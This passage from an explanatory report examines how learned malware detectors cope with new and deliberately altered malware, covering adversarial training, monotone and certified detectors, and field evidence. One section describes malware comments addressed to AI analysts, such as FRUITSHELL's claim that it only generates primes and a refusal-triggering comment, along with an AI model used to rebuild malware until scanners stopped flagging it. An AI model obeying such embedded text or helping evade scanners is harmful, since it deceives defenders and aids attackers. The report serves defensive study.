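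Bošanský and colleagues also tried to learn how malware changes. They trained a neural network, the generator, to turn malware from one period into something resembling malware of the same family from the next. They trained a second network to tell the generator's output from real malware of the later period, and trained the generator to fool it. Another pair of networks learned the reverse change, and training penalised the generators when applying both changes in turn did not recover the original. The researchers then applied the learned changes to current malware to simulate future samples. They also applied changes learned from one family to others, since malware authors copy each other.

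For this comparison, they kept only the 21 families that changed most in each collection, and replaced a quarter of the malware used in each training step with samples from one of three sources. The table shows the average change in detection rate, in percentage points, relative to ordinary retraining. They set the thresholds to give a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Source of the extra malware | EMBER2018 | Avast |
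|---|---|---|
| Altered to fool the detector | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Simulated from past changes | +1.3 | +3.2 |
| Real malware from the test period | +5.9 | +7.0 |

The last row is impossible in practice, but it shows how much a perfect forecast would have helped. The simulations gave about a fifth of that improvement on EMBER2018 and almost half on the Avast files, and in the best week they added 13 points. Samples altered to fool the detector gave essentially no improvement. Bošanský and colleagues suggest that such samples may never appear in reality, because they exploit one model's weaknesses, which real malware authors may have no reason or ability to exploit in the same way.

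Even the simulations provide little evidence about new families. They predict how known families will change, and the generator needs a family's name as an input. The researchers also chose the 21 families by comparing training data with test data, which nobody could do in advance.

Later results on Android are slightly more favourable to adversarial training. McFadden and colleagues hardened seven detectors and tested them on unaltered apps. In the first month after training, hardening lowered the average F1 score from 80.4 to 74.8. Over three years, it raised the average from 26.7 to 29.5, but that is still very poor, and only four of the seven detectors improved. Hardening adds many malicious samples to the training data, so the hardened detectors may have become more likely to flag any app, and F1 scores alone can't rule this out.

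*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, by researchers at Inria and CISPA, gives the most direct evidence on unseen families because its test families were separate from its training families. Without adversarial training, a random forest scored a randomly chosen malicious file above a randomly chosen harmless one 96.2% of the time. With it, the figure was 97.6%, which means over a third fewer wrongly ordered pairs. For another set of decision trees, the figure rose only from 97.5% to 97.6%. The paper doesn't report which families the 1,033 altered training samples came from, so some of the test families may not have been entirely unseen.

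So adversarial training may slightly lower the baseline miss rate on novel malware in some detectors. Such a small benefit fits Zaro's finding that network detectors could resist nearly every alteration and still miss most unseen attacks.

### Does the protection last?

McFadden and colleagues provide better evidence on the other benefit, because they attacked malware from the two years after their training data ended. They hardened each detector over 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new attack program with full access to the detector, collected every altered app that got through during this training, and added those apps to the detector's training data.

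After this hardening, newly trained attack programs succeeded only 9.9% of the time on average. The older attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which was not used in the hardening, succeeded 16.3% of the time. When McFadden and colleagues hardened the detector with that older attack instead, newly trained programs succeeded 62.4% of the time and the older attack 35.6%. The older attack always makes the change that lowers the detector's score most, so it keeps producing similar samples. A program that is still learning tries many different changes, so the detector has to handle more varied samples.

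One detector did much worse than average after hardening, and the older attack still fooled it 51% of the time. The researchers also tested the attacks only on malware that every detector in the comparison already caught, which probably excludes the least familiar files.

A more serious limit is that the protection depended on which alterations the attacker chose. The attack programs insert fragments of code from harmless apps. McFadden and colleagues repeated the hardening using only half of these fragments. Attackers limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time. The success rate rose as the researchers gave attackers more of the missing fragments, reaching 91.3% with the full set. The added fragments were of the same general type, so the attackers hadn't needed a new method. Li and colleagues similarly found that hardening a Windows detector against one kind of alteration gave little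 or no protection against another.

Retraining can also undo the protection. A hardened detector needs updates as malware changes, usually with newly labelled, unaltered files. McFadden and colleagues compared five approaches over three years, using 400 newly labelled apps a month for those that included retraining.

| Approach | Average F1 on unaltered apps | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening, no retraining | 26.7 | 99.9% |
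| Monthly retraining | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardening at the start | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardening at the start, then monthly retraining | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Hardening at the start, then retraining with a new round of hardening each month | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Retraining a hardened detector restored its accuracy but let almost a fifth of the attacks through. The combined method in the last row kept nearly all of the accuracy gained from retraining and the resistance to attacks gained from hardening. It needs more computation than ordinary retraining but no more labelled apps, because the developer generates the extra samples.

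But the attackers in this table were programs trained at the beginning, and they used the same strategy for three years while the detectors changed. These fixed attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time against detectors hardened at the start, whereas attackers trained afresh against such detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time in the earlier test. The 0.6% for the combined method is therefore probably far too low for an attacker who also adapts as the detectors change.

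### Scores that cannot fall

Adversarial training can't guarantee protection, because an attacker may find an alteration that the detector wasn't trained on. Another approach is to design the detector so that a whole class of alterations can't work.

Suppose that adding content to a program can never lower any of its features, and that the model's score never falls when a feature rises. Researchers call such a model monotone. If the detector flags file z and an attacker applies any change T that only adds content, then

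h(φ(T(z))) ≥ h(φ(z)) ≥ τ,

so the detector flags the altered file too. The attacker can add as much as they like. This also holds for malware of any family and any date, because the argument never mentions the training data. For novel malware that the detector catches, additions are useless. For novel malware that it misses, the guarantee does nothing.

Both conditions are necessary. Many standard features are proportions, such as the share of a file's text made up of a given character, so an attacker can lower them by adding other text. In the Inria–CISPA experiments, monotone decision trees using the standard EMBER features resisted 73.5% of attacks, slightly fewer than ordinary trees (75%). With 40 hand-picked features that are hard to lower, monotone trees resisted every attack. But these trees gave malware from unseen families a higher score than harmless software only 76% of the time,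 compared with 92% for ordinary trees using the same 40 features.

The Inria–CISPA paper also proves a converse, that any detector that resists a given set of alterations is equivalent to a monotone model applied to suitably transformed features. Its framework, ERDALT, is designed to learn the transformation from examples of attacks. For instance, if an attacker replaces one system function with an equivalent one, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same. The network's first layer learns combinations like this sum, which the known attacks can't lower, and a monotone network uses them to classify the program.

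ERDALT resisted 96% of attacks, compared with 82% for an ordinary neural network, and ranked malware from unseen families above harmless files slightly more often (93.0% against 91.6%). But its guarantee covers only alterations like those in its examples. Adversarially trained decision trees resisted about as many attacks and separated malware from harmless software better, so ERDALT's added complexity may not be worthwhile.

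Monotone models lose accuracy because they can't treat any feature of a file as evidence that it is harmless. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), from Kaspersky Lab, applied the idea to logs of a program's behaviour, so that further activity could only make the program look more suspicious. It reported some loss of accuracy. Herzog and colleagues cite a monotone Windows detector from the same year whose detection rate dropped by about 13%.

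Herzog and colleagues tried to reduce this drawback with an Android detector called MalSets. It converts each of an app's features, such as a permission or a web address, into a list of 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, it keeps only the highest value across the app's features. The score is a weighted sum of those maxima, with no negative weights. Adding a feature can't lower any maximum, so it can't lower the score.

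MalSets was trained on apps from 2021, updated every month with 400 labelled apps, and tested on apps from the 30 months starting in July 2022. It was compared with a version that allowed negative weights. The table gives F1 scores, with malware that evades detection counted as missed.

| Situation | Negative weights allowed | MalSets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 48.1 | 38.4 |
| Attacks on all detected malware, none of it used in retraining | 2.3 | 38.4 |
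| Attacks on all malware, with altered apps used in retraining | 36.7 | 38.4 |
| The same, but attackers also try to avoid being picked for labelling | 30.3 | 38.4 |

None of the five attacks tested got an app past MalSets. But MalSets scores almost 10 points lower than the other version when nobody attacks, and once the other version could learn from altered apps, MalSets led by only 2 to 8 points. Which is better depends on how much malware attackers alter and how quickly analysts label some of the altered malware.

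MalSets converts features with a general text encoder, so it can use features that never appeared in its training data. Letting it use them, instead of restricting it to a fixed list of 10,000 features, raised the F1 score from 35.0 to 38.4, and from 42.9 to 48.1 in the version with negative weights. This part of the design doesn't depend on monotonicity and is the more likely one to help with unfamiliar malware.

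It also eases a problem that no monotone model can avoid. If everything the detector registers about a malicious app is also present in some harmless app, the harmless app must score at least as high, so the detector can't flag the malicious app without flagging the harmless one too. By Herzog and colleagues' count, this applies to 32% of malware with the fixed list and 3% with the open one. New malware made entirely of ordinary parts, like the imaginary photo editor, would be in this group.

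The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or disguise suspicious features, and it doesn't prevent poisoning. An attacker could add harmless apps with features typical of malware to the training data, so that the detector learns to treat those features as harmless.

### Certified smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers another kind of guarantee, which covers any small change to a file, including removals. The detector makes many randomly damaged copies of the file, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, no small change to the file could have reversed the result.

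Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector divides a file's features into groups and makes copies of the file, each keeping a random 20% of the groups and blanking out the rest. An attacker who changes one group affects only the copies that keep it, about 20% of them. If the detector would flag more than 70% of all possible copies of the original, it would still flag more than half of the copies of the altered file. The detector can test only a sample of copies, so it has to allow for chance. If it flags 45 copies out of 50, the lower limit of a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 79%, and the file gets a certificate. If it flags 40 out of 50, the lower limit is about 67%, and the file gets no certificate, although the detector still calls it malicious.

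*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to Windows files. The method divides features into groups of about 50, keeps 80% of the groups in each copy, adds random noise to a tenth of the remaining features, and takes a vote over 50 copies. The simple counting argument above gives no guarantee at these settings, because changing one group could affect 80% of the copies. A guarantee would have to come from the noise or from a tight limit on how much each feature can change.

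Other schemes work on a file's raw bytes. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes bytes at random before each vote. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), RS-Del's certified accuracy is 91% for changes of up to 128 bytes. Many attackers can change far more than that, because a program can easily be a million bytes long and its author can add thousands more.

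Within its limits, a certificate gives an upper bound on total misses. Let D again be the detection rate on some group of malware before the attack, and let c be the share of those detected files that have a certificate. The detector already misses 1 − D. At worst, the attack succeeds on every detected file without a certificate, which adds D(1 − c). Therefore

total miss rate ≤ (1 − D) + D(1 − c) = 1 − D × c.

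If a detector catches 40% of novel malware and 70% of those detections are certified, an attack within the certified limit can raise the miss rate to at most 1 − 0.40 × 0.70 = 72%, which is 12 points above the 60% missed without an attack. Without certificates, the bound would be 100%. For a truly monotone detector facing an attacker who only adds content, the certified share c is 1, so the bound equals the miss rate without an attack.

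Developers would have to measure both D and c on novel malware before applying the bound to it. A detector may well catch unfamiliar files by narrower votes, so fewer of them would be certified. If c fell to 30%, the bound would rise to 88%. Giri and colleagues split their files at random into training and test sets, so a certified share measured on their test files would mostly reflect familiar malware.

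## Do malware authors use such attacks in practice?

Malware authors constantly change their files to avoid detection, but there is very little public evidence that they optimise those changes against a learned detector, as researchers do. Analysts mostly find packing, rewriting and trial and error. Since 2025 they have also found malware that uses language models to disguise itself, or that is designed to mislead the language models defenders use. None of the cases below establishes that malware got past a learned detector in a real attack because of such a change.

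### Ordinary evasion and optimised attacks

An attack is optimised against a model if the attacker uses the model's outputs or internal numbers to choose what to change. Attackers can pack a file without using either, so a packed file may evade a learned detector as well as signatures only by accident.

| Practice | What guides the changes | Aimed at a learned detector? |
|---|---|---|
| Packing or encrypting the file | General experience | Not specifically |
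| Rewriting until scanners stop flagging the file | Scanners' verdicts | Only if a scanner contains a learned model |
| Black-box attack | Scores or verdicts from the target or a substitute | Yes |
| White-box attack | The model's internal numbers | Yes |

The two middle rows differ mainly in who searches for changes that evade the scanner. A malware author who edits a file by hand and rescans it is running a slow version of a black-box attack, perhaps without knowing that the scanner contains a learned model.

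Language models could make the manual version much faster. The security company ReversingLabs discusses a case described by the AI developer Anthropic in which an operator had a model rebuild the malware every time a scanner flagged it. ReversingLabs also received five builds of one malicious program in 25 days, each with a different digital fingerprint, but couldn't tell whether AI had produced them. The five builds fell into only two code variants, so the features a learned detector uses may have been much more alike than the fingerprints were.

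This rewriting makes it harder to separate novel malware from evasive malware. Malware authors write new versions partly because detectors catch the old ones, so some malware that is new by date, or even by family, was written to evade detection. Time-split tests include these files, so their baseline miss rates probably already include some deliberate evasion. That part can't be subtracted, because nobody can tell from a file why its author changed it. The initially undetected files in EMBER2024 are ambiguous in the same way.

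### The argument that real attackers don't compute gradients

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers use simple tactics instead of computing gradients to find the small changes that would lower a model's score fastest. It argues that security practitioners have therefore given little priority to defences against adversarial machine learning.

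Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from this kind of attack. They also asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot fake websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been around for decades.

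This is some of the best field evidence that unfamiliar inputs cause more trouble than optimised attacks, but it covers only pages near the detector's decision boundary, where its classification was uncertain. An optimised attack can push an input far onto the harmless side of that boundary, as Yang, Lie and Papernot's did with malware. The sample therefore leaves out the attacks that worked best, because the detector would have classified those pages as harmless with high confidence.

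They also argue that researchers usually measure the effort behind an attack in queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to fool phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, not on an attack algorithm. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

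Later work partly supports this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for network intrusion detectors, since outsiders can't read a deployed model's gradients or freely query it, and considers simple, blind changes the most practical attack. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed practitioners and concluded that the attacks researchers study apply to real systems, but that researchers often assume attackers know more than they would in practice.

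A stronger reply is that attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that part of Gmail's malware detection was vulnerable to altered files. The paper's own attack used gradients, but it suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one. Many of the attacks on malware detectors described earlier also need only a score or a verdict from the detector. So learned detectors could face optimised attacks even if no criminal computes a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge in their conference poster that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

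The best-known bypass of a commercial learned detector is from 2019, when researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber reported that a single technique got almost 90% of 384 malicious files past Cylance's antivirus product. Cylance replied that the technique bypassed only one of the product's components, in some circumstances, and issued a fix. The files were already known malware, and researchers rather than malware authors had altered them.

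### Malware that rewrites itself

PROMPTFLUX, which Google's researchers found in June 2025, comes closest to automating evasion inside the malware. It uses Gemini, Google's language model, to rewrite its own source code and saves the new version so that it runs at startup. According to Decipher's *Google* (2025), a news report, one module was designed to query Gemini periodically for new code that would evade antivirus software. Google classed the malware as experimental. These accounts give no evidence that a rewritten version got past a detector that had caught the previous one.

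By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) listed four malware families that used language models for disguise, including PROMPTFLUX, and described such uses as "often experimental". Two of the others, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, were used in real operations against Ukrainian organisations. Their developers had apparently asked a language model for large amounts of harmless code to surround the malicious part. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving status in 32 places, for no useful purpose. In CANFAIL, comments that the model seems to have written identify unused blocks of code.

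The decoy code closely resembles the padding that researchers use in evasion attacks and the help text that fooled the toy detector. Unlike in those cases, nobody has shown that the malware's authors were targeting a particular model. The Google report gives no detection rates with and without the decoy code, so its effect is unknown. The decoy code could even make the malware easier to detect, because 32 pointless checks are an unusual pattern that a detector could learn.

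Not all malware that contains AI uses it to hide. Ukraine's government discovered the AI-powered malware PROMPTSTEAL in July 2025, and Google linked its use to Russian military hackers. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) describes it as a program that takes prompts like a chatbot and is built to move around a system and steal data. Taking prompts may make the malware more flexible after it gets in, but it isn't an attack on a malware detector.

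### Text written for AI analysts

Some defenders now give a suspicious file's text to a language model and ask what the file does. Malware authors have responded by adding sentences addressed to the model. A language model that judges whether a file is malicious is also a learned detector, although it works quite differently from the decision trees and neural networks in most of the experiments above.

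In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) traced the practice through 84 samples from four malware families, which Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In the earliest family, FRUITSHELL, a comment addressed to AI models describes the script as harmless code that only generates prime numbers. The comment does nothing when the script runs, and it can work only if the model fails to separate the analyst's instructions from the file's contents.

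The best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. This shows that such text can mislead the kind of system it is written for, but not what share of real attacks succeeded.

Over 15 months, Fetterman found FRUITSHELL's comment copied word for word into nine other scripts from at least four separate actors. None of the nine was a FRUITSHELL variant. This matters for novel malware because an author can add the same comment, unchanged, to any script, including one from a brand-new family. It is unknown whether the comment helped any of the nine, and defenders can search for it because it has to be readable text.

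Other malware authors try to make the model stop reading. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (September 2026) describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. Its opening comment contains a request that AI models are known to refuse, apparently to make a model refuse to analyse any of the file. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reports name no model or product that the trick defeated. It also recommends that a refusal trigger further checks, which would make the trick counterproductive.

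More recently, a software developer released a tool in October 2026 to stop language models from reverse-engineering commercial programs. SentinelLabs, the research arm of a security company, found 210 files on VirusTotal that matched its rule for spotting the tool, according to CBINEWS's *本用于对抗AI逆向工程的工具，正被拿来藏匿恶意代码* (2026). At least five antivirus products flagged 32 of them. Two seemed to be test builds of a Brazilian banking trojan, and 19 products flagged each. The tool slowed AI analysis but did not prevent it. After a briefing on the tool's methods, SentinelLabs' own AI system worked out what one of the two test builds did. The system also reached the main findings on two harmless benchmark files without a briefing, but it used up its budget before finishing the report.

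### How much AI-written malware reaches victims

McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, studied 405 samples for the security company Palo Alto Networks. They ranged from malware that merely imitated AI brands to malware that let a model choose its actions. Only 12 had appeared on computers running the company's main endpoint product. About 97% existed only on VirusTotal and in sandboxes, and many were experiments or security tests. The company's products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer, and McBroom concludes that "The AI component does not evade detection."

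That conclusion comes from a company assessing its own products, and it covers only malware the company could recognise as AI-related. AI-written malware may contain no sign of its origin. But in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats*, 560 of the 832 attackers' accounts studied (67%) were used to prepare for attacks with AI's help, for example by writing malware. Both findings can be true because a person can ask AI for malware and never use it, or use it without anyone learning how it was written.

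Much of this malware may also be poor. Arctic Wolf, another security company, found AI-written samples that didn't run at all, which suggests that their authors were still experimenting. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which draws on material that attackers left behind, reports that novices had limited success while skilled users built sophisticated tools. The skilled users matter more here because, if they can rewrite a whole program with little effort instead of repacking it, static detectors will have to classify more files that behave like old malware but share little code with it. None of these sources measures whether detectors miss such files more often.

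### Missing a file is not the same as an intrusion

In most of the experiments in earlier sections, an attack counts as successful if one model classifies a malicious file as harmless. In a real product, the file may still have to get past signatures, reputation checks (such as how many other computers have run it) and monitoring of what it does once it starts. An analyst may then investigate anything odd. Rewriting a file can make the reputation check harder to pass, because a file that nobody has run before has no good record.

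Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The system also doesn't respond instantly, so an attacker may not find out which change affected the result, or even that a machine-learning model was involved.

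Other layers reduce the number of files that get through, but not necessarily an attack's relative effect. Suppose an attack raises a static model's miss rate from 20% to 80%, and the remaining layers stop 90% of whatever the model misses. The share of malware that gets through then rises from 2% to 8%. That is an increase of 6 percentage points, compared with 60 without the other layers, but it is still a fourfold increase. The attack does more damage if the layers depend on each other, as in Ponte and colleagues' system, where a very low static score lets a file skip the behavioural check.

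### The samples that nobody has

Like test sets, field data contain only malware that somebody noticed, so the better an attack works, the less likely it is to appear in them. Suppose attackers optimise 100 of 1,000 new malicious files to evade a detector, which then catches 10 of those and 720 of the other 900. Optimised files make up 10% of the malware but only 1.4% of what the detector caught. An analyst who studied only the caught files would underestimate how common such attacks are.

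Some missed files turn up later, when a victim reports a theft or another product flags them. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes how Talos finds candidates for AI-related malware by looking for traces such as prompts and the addresses of AI services. This works for malware like PROMPTFLUX, which has to contact a model while it runs. But it would miss a program that an attacker had used a model to rewrite beforehand, on their own computer, if no such traces remained in the file.

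Even when investigators recover a file that a detector missed, they can rarely tell why it got through. To show that an adversarial change was responsible, they would need the version from before the change and the detector as it was that day, so they could check that it would have caught the original. Attackers seldom leave the earlier version behind. Without it, investigators can't tell a program that got through because its author tuned it against a model from a new one that the detector would have missed anyway.
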